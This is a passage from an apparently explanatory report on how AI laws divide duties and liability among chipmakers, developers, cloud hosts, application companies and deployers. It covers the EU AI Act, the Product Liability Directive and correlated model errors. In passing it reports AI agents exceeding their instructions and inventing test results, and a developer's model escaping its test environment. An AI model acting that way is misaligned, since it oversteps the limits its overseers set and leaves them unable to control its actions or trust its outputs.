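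Suppliers might also tell customers about serious incidents in other products that use the same component. This could be especially useful because a hospital sees only its own errors, while a developer may hear about similar errors from hundreds of customers.

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system. Suppliers could also avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it. These limits would keep rules meant for hiring tools from applying to every web service. But the approach is weakest in long chains, where companies know least about each other. A developer two links up the chain would owe the hiring company nothing under Article 25(4). The platform between them would have to get the information through its own contract, and a small platform has little bargaining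 power against a large developer. Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely does not address these earlier links and asks for guidance on them.

### Three ways to assign liability

A company that knows how to prevent a harm still needs a reason to do it, and liability can provide one. Suppose a wrong dose does $1 million of harm to a patient. A court finds the application company 50% at fault, the hospital 30% and the developer 20%. The application company is bankrupt and has only $100,000 left.

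| Liability rule | Patient recovers | Application company pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the application company is liable | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Each party pays its share of the fault | $600,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $540,000 | $360,000 |

Under joint and several liability, a party that pays the patient in full can ask the others to contribute. The figures in the table apply if the hospital and the developer split the missing $400,000 in proportion to their fault.

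Making one party liable is the simplest rule. An injured person knows whom to sue, and the liable company knows it will have to pay. But lawmakers have to pick a party that can both prevent the harm and afford the damages, and the other parties then have less reason to be careful. Companies may also try to blame the technology. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

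Dividing liability by fault is fairer to the companies but harder on the patient, who has to prove what each company did wrong and loses whatever a bankrupt one can't pay. Fault also usually depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have already put companies on notice that agents can exceed their instructions, even if nobody can predict exactly how. Their argument is convincing for familiar problems such as invented test results, but less so for new kinds of failure.

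Joint and several liability protects the patient best. It also gives solvent companies a reason to choose their business partners carefully, so a developer might require its customers to have insurance. Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers, and each year 1 in 1,000 of them leaves it to pay a $1 million judgment. That costs the developer $10 million a year, or $1,000 per customer, which it could add to its prices. If the typical judgment were $100 million, the developer would need to add $100,000 per customer, and many small clinics could no longer afford the model.

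### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, uses joint and several liability. It requires manufacturers to pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and it explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), who is about to release an app himself, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that build their own software.

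The maker of a component is also liable if the component is defective and makes the finished product defective. A foundation model inside the notes software would probably count as a component. An injured patient could then sue the application company, the model's developer or both, and either might have to pay the full amount. The developer would have a defence if the defect was due to the application company's design of the product.

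The same rule therefore affects the layers differently. A chip that works correctly isn't defective just because a model running on it gets a dose wrong, so the chipmaker isn't liable. A hospital that only uses the software isn't its manufacturer, but the patient may still be able to sue the hospital for negligence. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it can be liable as a manufacturer.

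The directive also makes manufacturers responsible for faulty updates and missing security updates while the software is under their control. A developer keeps that control if it runs its model on its own servers but gives it up if it releases the weights. The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the product.

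Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, the causal link, or both, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Courts can also order companies to present evidence in an understandable form. These rules reduce victims' disadvantage against companies that know much more about the software.

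The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination by itself, so a qualified applicant rejected by a hiring tool would usually have no claim. American law may hold companies further up the supply chain liable in such cases. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court let a claim proceed that a supplier of screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The directive also wouldn't have helped Hugging Face after the July break-in, because it compensates only individuals and covers only products on the market or in service.

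The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. EU countries had until 9 December to put it into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft, according to Januschewsky. A victim generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so courts in countries that missed the deadline may have to rely on older national law.

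National laws will also differ on a defence that normally lets manufacturers avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when they released the product. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often learn about failures only after release. Germany is keeping it for most products, while Finland continues to exclude it.

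The Commission also proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development, which would fill the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets requirements for companies and lets regulators fine them, and it gives victims no general right to compensation.

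### Whether one liability rule could replace tailored duties

A single liability rule for every layer could lead companies to take precautions suited to each layer, without lawmakers having to identify the least-cost avoider. In the dosing example, joint and several liability would make the companies together responsible for all $20 million of harm. They could prevent $16 million of it by spending $3 million on checks in the application. If patients usually sued the developer, it would gain by paying the application company to add those checks. The companies also know their own costs better than a legislature does.

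Liability works only if the companies expect to pay for the harm. In the dosing example, the checks save them money only if they expect to pay for more than about 19% of it (3 divided by 16). But many victims never sue. A patient may not find out that the dose was wrong, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability may also fail people who can't afford lawyers and groups whose members each lose only a little. The directive's presumptions can help a patient who suspects the software, but not one who doesn't. Requiring the hospital to keep and review records of dosing errors would help both patients, whereas a chipmaker has no such records to keep.

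Larger damages only partly make up for claims that are never brought. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research showing that the certainty of punishment deters people much more than its severity. A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. A $100,000 precaution would halve that chance and save other people an expected $2.5 million. But it would save the start-up only an expected $10,000, because the start-up can lose at most $2 million.

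Joint and several liability helps if the start-up's suppliers are also responsible and can pay. Otherwise, lawmakers could require the start-up to buy insurance. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, would discourage companies from using AI agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Any insurance requirement would have to depend on the risk a company creates, so it would probably differ between a chipmaker and a company that runs agents.

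Insurance and joint liability both fail if the harm is large enough. If a developer worth $500 billion contributed to a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 5% of the damage, and the other companies in the chain might not be able to cover the rest. No payment could compensate the people who died. For this kind of harm, the law has to require precautions beforehand, and in the weapons example the developer can take them most cheaply.

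Companies can also use contracts to pass losses to weaker parties. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses from its AI agent. A developer could similarly require a small application company to reimburse it for any damages it has to pay. If the small company can afford this, the developer has less reason to fix faults that only the developer can fix. Under joint and several liability, the developer still has to pay if the small company goes bankrupt.

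The directive stops companies from using contracts to limit what they owe victims, but it mostly lets them decide among themselves how to split the damages. A manufacturer can agree to give up its right to recover damages from a small company that supplied defective software, but it doesn't have to. A legal duty to disclose faults could be harder to remove by contract. The developer of the notes model might get its customer to cover the damages from a wrong dose, but it would still have to warn that customer about the decimal points.

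## Concerns that grow with scale and the case for uniform rules

The same rule could require companies at every layer, from the chipmaker to the application company, to warn the next company about known faults. Some concerns about AI grow with scale, and leaving them to a single layer can seem reckless, which is one reason to want more uniform rules like this. But "scale" has at least three meanings here, and they support different rules.

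A harm can grow with the number of products that share a component, for example if every hospital's notes software uses the same flawed model. It can grow with a model's capability, because a model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful to an attacker. It can also grow with the number of parties who could each cause it. If 500 companies hold copies of a dangerous model, a thief could try to steal it from any of them.

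### When products share a component

Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance each year that its notes software fails badly. If the failures are independent, the chance that the software fails at ten or more hospitals in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. If all 100 use one model and the failures come from one flaw in it, the chance that the software fails at all of them together is 1%.

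The expected number of failures is one a year in both cases, so an average wouldn't reveal the difference. But when one hospital fails, its neighbours can take patients and lend staff, and when all of them fail, nobody can. Suppose damage grows with the square of *N*, the number of hospitals that fail at once (counting failures in the same year as simultaneous). The expected damage is then

independent failures: E[*N*²] = Var(*N*) + E[*N*]² = 0.99 + 1 ≈ 2

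one shared flaw: E[*N*²] = 0.01 × 100² = 100.

This calculation assumes that damage grows with the square of the number of failures. If damage were proportional to the number of failures, sharing a model would do no extra harm. A shared model could also be more reliable than the models it replaces, since a supplier with 100 customers can afford more testing than a supplier with one, and a single repair reaches every hospital. But if damage does grow with the square, the shared model's yearly chance of failure would have to fall from 1% to 0.02% to bring the expected damage back down to 2.

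Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If the failures of any two hospitals have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected damage is

0.99(1 + 99*ρ*) + 1.

A correlation of only 0.1 gives about 12, six times the damage from independent failures.

Hospitals could end up in this position even if each chose sensibly. A market in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm is usually called a *monoculture*. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 proof that a monoculture can leave society worse off even when the shared algorithm is better than each alternative. The paper adds that most research on monoculture looks at one-off decisions. In financial markets, by contrast, AI agents react to prices that other agents have just moved, so shared errors can build up over time.

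### Whether different models make different mistakes

Hospitals could protect themselves by buying from different developers if those developers' models made independent mistakes. To test this, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models' answers on about 12,000 from another. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers.

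On the first leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

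Random guessing is too low a baseline for how often models share wrong answers, since some wrong answers tempt anyone who half understands the question. Tieman and Markou (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026) allowed for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match. They tested 38 models from 20 providers and measured how much structure two models' writing shares by checking whether a file-compression program shrinks the texts better together than apart. Pairs whose writing shared less structure tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest.

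Tieman and Markou used this measure to pick groups of five models that were as different as possible, and let each group answer by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. Avoiding about one wrong answer in ten is useful, but the reduction could be far larger if the models' errors were independent. They think the benefit is small partly because current models differ so little. A hospital that keeps a second supplier is therefore better protected against an outage than against a mistake that both suppliers' models make.

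Copies of one model offer even less protection. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the forecast errors of ten agents running on the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, which made the group equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent alone (70.2%). With a correlation that high, the 100 hospitals' expected damage would be about 69.

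If hiring models share errors, the same applicant could be rejected by many employers. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interviews. When the employers used language models, around 20% got none, even if every employer used a different model. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but shared errors also make it harder for a good applicant whom one model underrates to find an employer whose model disagrees.

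Monoculture also had advantages in the simulation. When each employer had one job to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the employers used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had more offers to choose from. Employers hired the best candidates most reliably when they used the latest model from each company, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. A rule that forced employers to use different models could therefore push some employers towards worse ones.

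### How financial regulators treat shared suppliers

Financial regulators already supervise technology suppliers that many banks share. In Britain, a "critical third party" is a supplier whose disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* records that the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added five more in November, including Bloomberg and BlackRock (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Three regulators jointly oversee these suppliers, but only for the services on which the financial system depends. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

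None of the nine is a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of financial firms' high-materiality systems.

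The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says the supervisors consider how important a supplier is to the system, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it. The supervisors designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including cloud, data centre and network companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The first annual report under the act attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). That figure covers all technology, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular.

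PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that European regulators have since signalled that this oversight could extend to specialist AI companies. Research from the European Central Bank (ECB) supports that step. The ECB found that institutions that share a technology could face common risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. For example, if one bank used a model to score loans and another used the same model to detect fraud, an outage would stop both tasks.

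These regimes are tailored, since banks have the same duties whether their supplier is unusual or popular, but a popular supplier gets extra supervision because so many banks depend on it. The hospital example supports the same approach. Each hospital sees only its own 1% chance of failure, which is the same whether or not the other 99 use that model. Only the supplier, or a regulator with every hospital's records, can see that the failures would all happen at the same time.

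### Capability and the number of parties

When a concern grows with capability, rules should be stricter for more capable models. For example, a developer needs to contain a model during testing if it can break into company networks, but not if it only sorts invoices. Strictness should therefore differ even between companies in the same layer, and compute thresholds in law are meant to achieve this. Greater capability also increases the harm that could result from failures at some other companies, such as a cloud provider that stores the model's weights. But it doesn't give a chipmaker any new way to check what the model does.

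The number of parties is a better reason for treating companies alike. Suppose each of *n* parties independently has a chance *q* of causing the same disaster in a year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 0.1%, the overall chance is 0.5% with five parties, 39% with 500 and over 99% with 5,000. To keep the overall chance at 0.5%, each of 500 parties would have to reduce its own chance to about 0.001%. Exempting companies that each pose a tiny risk can therefore leave a large overall risk.

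This supports the same rule for everyone who could cause the disaster, whichever layer they work in, but not for everyone in the supply chain. The rule would apply to a developer, a cloud provider and an application company that each hold a copy of dangerous weights, but not to a hospital that only sends text to the model.

### Where a common minimum works best

A common minimum is most useful when protection is only as good as the least careful party. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways people's efforts to protect each other can combine. In the simplest, the efforts add up. In a "weakest link" problem, the smallest effort determines the result. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the water comes in at the lowest stretch. In a "best shot" problem, only the largest effort counts, as when several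 batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

Suppose a unit of protection costs a model developer $1 million and its cloud host $4 million. The table compares the cheapest way to reach a protection level of 10 with the cheapest rule that sets the same minimum for both.

| How efforts combine | Overall protection | Cheapest way to reach 10 | Cheapest common minimum that reaches 10 |
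|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Developer provides 10: $10 million | Each provides 5: $25 million |
| Weakest link | min(*x*₁, *x*₂) | Each provides 10: $50 million | Each provides 10: $50 million |
| Best shot | max(*x*₁, *x*₂) | Developer provides 10: $10 million | Each provides 10: $50 million |

The common minimum wastes money in the sum and best-shot cases, because it makes the company with higher costs do work that the other could do more cheaply. It wastes nothing in the weakest-link case. If the developer provides 10 and the host provides 4, protection is only 4, and nothing more that the developer spends will change that. The host has to reach 10 too, even though its costs are four times as high. (Whether a level of 10 is worth $50 million is a separate question.)

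Guarding model weights is a weakest-link problem if the developer and the cloud host each hold a usable copy, since a thief needs only one. If a rule bound only developers, the thief would target the host. Both companies therefore need the same level of protection, though their methods would differ. The developer might limit which employees can download the weights, while the host keeps its other customers away from the machines that store them.

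Engineering can change which case applies. If the host stores only an encrypted copy of the weights and the developer keeps the key elsewhere, a thief has to get past both companies. Excellent protection at either one is then enough, so the problem becomes closer to best shot. A weakest-link rule also serves no purpose once a developer publishes the weights.

Many other safety problems fit the sum or best-shot case. Removing dangerous material from training data is close to best shot, since one developer's work protects every product built on the model. Finding faults in notes software is closer to a sum, because the developer and the application company may each find faults the other would miss. In both cases, the least-cost avoider should do more of the work.

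### The argument for one rule

The general argument for uniform rules has four premises:

1. The concern arises at every layer.
2. Rules that differ between layers leave gaps.
3. Companies move their activities into the gaps.
4. A common rule closes them.

Some tailored rules create gaps, but not all do. Regulators could require a doctor to sign each summary and the developer to filter its training data without either rule creating a gap in the other. Gaps usually appear where a duty depends on a label that a company can avoid. For example, the software trade group BSA argues in *Unpacking the AI Stack* that a company shouldn't count as a model's provider if it builds a modified model directly into its own application and doesn't sell the model separately. Under that rule, a company that removed a model's safeguards would have a developer's duties if it sold the modified model separately,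 but not if it sold it only as part of its own app.

There is some evidence that companies move into gaps in regulation. When the United States restricted chip exports to China, Chinese companies rented the chips in other countries. But that gap was between countries, so a uniform rule for every layer within the United States would not have closed it. A uniform rule closes a gap only if it covers the companies that would move there and those companies can comply.

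The argument's strength therefore depends on the rule, and whistleblower protection is one of the best cases for it. A worker at a data labelling firm, a cloud provider or a hospital may learn of a danger that their employer is hiding, and a ban on punishing workers who report it would mean the same thing at all three. Companies that wouldn't have punished anyone would have to do very little to comply. If the law protected only model developers' employees, a cloud engineer who noticed that someone was copying a model's weights would take a greater risk by reporting it than a developer's employee would. The rule would also have to cover contractors, or a company could avoid it by outsourcing the work.

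Incident reporting also suits a common rule, especially a common form. Suppose 100 hospitals each report one wrong dose. If the form requires them to name the underlying model, a regulator can see that the errors share a fault. Without a common form, the errors may look unrelated. The events that trigger a report would still have to differ across layers. A hospital can report that a patient got the wrong dose, while a developer can report that a model escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July. A chipmaker would rarely know of either kind of event.

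A basic security duty for all companies is reasonable because every company can install updates and control who has access to its systems. Above that level, the weakest-link argument applies only to companies that hold the same valuable asset. Requiring a small clinic to secure its appointment system to the same standard as a developer's most advanced model would cost the clinic a great deal without making the model safer.

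A ban on hiring discrimination can use the same words for everyone because it applies to whoever makes the decision or acts on that person's behalf. It applies to Nvidia because Nvidia hires engineers, not because of what its customers compute on its chips. But the ban may miss harm from shared components. Kim and colleagues point out that New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but few people have studied the effect of many employers using the same one. An employer's audit can show how that employer treats different groups, but not whether every other employer is rejecting the same people.

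Truthful disclosure involves both a ban on false statements about safety and a duty to volunteer information. The ban works equally well at every layer, whether a chipmaker exaggerates its location checks or a developer conceals its incidents. The duty has to be more specific, because a law that required both the developer and the hospital to disclose "all relevant safety information" would leave each to guess what that meant. The developer can disclose how often its model misreads decimal points, and the hospital can tell patients that software summarises their consultations.

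### Duties that some layers can't carry out

A rule that required every organisation to assess its product for bias would also cover chipmakers. Curl and Rozenshtein list three ways bias can enter an AI system: unrepresentative data, prejudices recorded in the data, and the objective that developers set. None of these is in the chip, which multiplies numbers the same way no matter whom the data describes. The chipmaker could file an empty report, or ask its customers for records about the people their systems assess, which would spread personal data to another company.

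Application companies face a milder version of this problem. An application company can test whether its hiring tool rejects qualified women, but it can't inspect the training data of a model it rents. The law could require each company to assess bias "as far as it is able". That wording would be uniform, but a regulator would still have to work out what it meant for each layer, which is most of the work of writing tailored rules.

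Uniform rules can also make several companies do the same work. If the developer, the application company and the hospital each had to check whether the notes software invents blood tests, the patient would ultimately pay for all three checks. The repetition may be worthwhile, since one company can catch what another misses. If each of two checks misses 20% of faults and the misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both.

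But the misses may not be independent, particularly if both companies use AI models to do the checking. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. If the misses of the two checks have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of faults that get past both is

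0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8 × *ρ*.

With the correlation of 0.68 from the forecasting experiment, the second check would reduce the missed faults from 20% to about 15%, instead of the 4% expected if the two checks missed faults independently. Requiring one check by software and another by a doctor would be better than requiring the same check twice.

### Fixed costs

Some duties, such as an outside audit or a written risk plan, cost about the same however large the company is, because they take a certain amount of work even if the product has few customers. If a uniform rule cost every company $200,000 a year, it would take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's.

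| Company's yearly revenue | Cost of the rule as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% |
| $10 million | 2% |
| $1 billion | 0.02% |
| $200 billion | 0.0001% |

If companies keep 10% of their revenue as profit, complying with the rule would cost a company with $2 million in revenue all of its profit, and smaller companies would lose money. Some would close or sell to a larger rival. More hospitals would then end up with the same few products, which could increase the risk of correlated failure. The largest companies might welcome such a rule, since it would cost them almost nothing and remove some competitors.

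Exempting small companies avoids this cost but brings back the problem of many parties that each pose a small risk. A small company can also do a lot of damage if it strips the safeguards from a capable model. If the cost were instead a share of revenue, such as 0.1%, the company with $1 million in revenue would spend $1,000, which probably wouldn't buy a useful audit, while the giant would spend $200 million, perhaps on a product that needs very little testing.

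It makes sense to consider what each duty costs when deciding whether to exempt small companies. Complying with bans on lying and on punishing whistleblowers has almost no fixed cost, so small companies don't need an exemption from them. Whether a company needs an expensive audit should depend on how dangerous its product is. When many small companies use the same model, its developer could pay for one test of the model and share the results with them, so that each would have to test only what it had changed.

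### Uniform aims with different duties

Supporters of uniform rules can reply that only the aims need to be uniform, and that each company can choose its own means. BSA, which opposes uniform duties, takes nearly the same position. BSA writes that all companies should act responsibly, but that legal requirements should depend on a company's role. (Software companies have an interest in light duties for themselves, though that doesn't make the principle wrong.)

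This reply answers the objection about chipmakers and bias, because a chipmaker would have no specific duty to test for bias. But accepting it means giving up the claim that the law should require the same things of every layer. The remaining disagreement is about how much a shared aim adds to a list of specific duties.

A shared aim adds little on its own, because each company could leave the work to the others. Joint and several liability would discourage that, but only for harms that lead to lawsuits.

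A shared aim is more useful as a fallback for cases that the specific duties miss. For example, a cloud provider whose only specific duties are to verify customers' identities and protect model weights could notice a customer's agents ordering thousands of unnecessary blood tests and legally ignore it. A general duty to act on serious dangers that a company knows about and can easily reduce would require the provider to warn the customer. The same wording could apply to every layer, and a small company that knew of no such danger would have nothing to file.

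## How current laws and bills divide duties among the layers

No major AI law imposes duties on every layer. Legislatures have mostly written specific duties for the layers that worry them. The table compares six sets of rules.

| Rules | Who has duties | What triggers them | Main duties | Who enforces them | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on models | Model developers | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, plus testing and risk reduction for the largest models | The EU's AI Office | Chipmakers, cloud providers, data suppliers |
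| EU rules on high-risk systems | Application companies, deployers | A listed use such as hiring, or a role in a regulated product | Assessment before sale, human oversight in use | Mostly national authorities | Most lower-risk products |
| US export controls | Chip exporters and data centre operators | The chips' performance, their destination and the customer's home country | A licence | The Commerce Department | Models and applications |
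| Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the largest models | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for high revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports | Mainly state attorneys general | Application companies, deployers |
| State laws on particular uses | Mostly application companies and deployers | A use such as hiring, pricing or therapy | Disclosure, audits or a ban | State and city authorities | Most model developers |
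| China's rules on generative AI | Companies that offer services to the public | Offering the service in China | Lawful training data, control of content, labels | Mainly the internet regulator | Systems that companies use only internally |

Only the export controls place duties directly on the hardware layer, and no measure in the table places duties on data suppliers as such. The conditions that trigger duties also differ. Suppose a small company in Paris fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants. It uses too little computation to count as the model's developer under the EU's one-third test, but it will have heavy duties as the maker of a hiring tool.

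### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives different duties to model developers, application companies and deployers. A model developer must document how it trained and tested its model, pass information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A company that sells a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool, must manage its risks, design it so that people can oversee it, and complete a conformity assessment. An employer that uses the tool must assign people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it poses a risk.

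Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

Chipmakers have no duties under the Act for supplying chips. The Act affects cloud providers and data suppliers mainly through their customers. For example, a developer that must secure a systemic-risk model's physical infrastructure will probably write security terms into its contract with the cloud provider. A supplier that sells outdated medical textbooks as training data has no comparable duty to check them, although the developer must describe its training data in the public summary.

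The duties start at different times. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model developers' duties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material, and the marking of AI content by older systems |
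| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The EU can enforce its rules on models about 16 months before its high-risk rules for hiring tools apply. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a safety floor on the developer alone never backfires, which is some reason to regulate developers first. But better model documentation does little for an applicant whom a badly designed hiring tool rejects. Until December 2027, that applicant must rely mainly on other laws, such as discrimination and data protection law.

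The Omnibus also changed which products count as high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a component that only assists users or adds convenience doesn't have a "safety function". If the notes software is part of a larger medical device, its maker could argue that it only saves doctors some typing. But a component still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers health, and a regulator could reply that software endangers health when it invents a blood test.

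### Enforcement in the EU

The AI Office can request documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. Fines for model developers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and argues that the AI Office's first months of enforcement will determine whether they treat the code as a serious commitment.

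Who supervises an application depends partly on who owns the model inside it. If Google sold a hiring tool built on its own Gemini model, the AI Office would normally supervise both. If an independent company built the same tool on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the tool. An outside employer that used either tool would answer to a national authority. This arrangement works better for companies that work at several layers, because one regulator can trace a fault from the model into the product. With the independent company's tool, two regulators would have to share what they know.

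### A ban with different duties

The EU's new ban on sexual images made without consent requires different things of different companies. It covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people. A company may not sell an AI system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company hasn't taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering prompts or cleaning the training data.

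Deployers break the ban only if they use a system intending to make forbidden images. An advertising agency that uses an image generator with weak safeguards to draw furniture doesn't break it, even if the generator produces a forbidden image by accident. This division of duties matches what each company controls, since the agency can't retrain the model but can decide what to ask for.

A model can't tell whether the person in an image consented, so the consent safeguard belongs in the application. Under the ban, the provider of a system intended for making intimate images also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

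### Whether the duties follow control and foresight

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues that the Act's division of duties follows four principles. A party should have more responsibility if it has more control over the system, can better foresee the harm, benefits more from the product, or is better able to prevent the harm. For example, a developer controls training and can test for general dangers, while a hospital using the system controls whether doctors review the output and can foresee that they might rely on it too much.

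The principles explain much of the Act, but they can conflict. Under the benefit principle, Nvidia would have substantial duties because it earns a great deal from AI. The Act gives chipmakers none, which makes sense only if control and foresight matter more. The principles also conflict over open-weight models. Teichmann says the Act relaxes some duties for their developers because they give up control over how people use the models. But these developers chose to give up that control, and they can easily foresee that someone will remove the safeguards.

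The Act's duties also match developers' control less closely than Teichmann suggests. The duty to reduce risks is in Article 55 and covers only models with systemic risk. Teichmann places a duty to reduce risks before release in Article 53, which mostly requires documentation, the copyright policy and the data summary. Developers of models without systemic risk decide what their models learn but have no general duty under the Act to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests that this gap could matter, because their models had only 6.9 billion parameters and filtering took little compute.

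Teichmann's argument is conceptual, so it isn't evidence that companies carry out the duties or that the duties reduce harm. He describes a significant grey area over when fine-tuning a model makes a company its provider. He suggests asking who controls the fault and can fix it. This is a good way to assign a repair, but it is difficult for a company to apply when it needs to know its duties in advance.

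One change in the Omnibus provides some evidence of where the Act's original division of duties went wrong. The Act had required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The legislators concluded that one strict duty didn't suit such different organisations and was particularly burdensome for small ones, so companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning.

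The other change concerns bias. Companies often need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to check whether a system discriminates. The original Act gave special permission to use such data for this purpose only to providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends that permission, under strict conditions, to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, because bias can arise in their work too. An employer can therefore use such data to look for bias that its supplier missed, though the permission doesn't require it to.

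### The American division

The United States divides duties among the layers through separate federal and state rules that nobody designed as a whole. Federal export controls cover chips and some of the data centres that rent them out. Federal agencies apply older laws to products and their users. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission pursues employers that discriminate. States have added rules for developers of the largest models and for particular uses.

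California passed the first state law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

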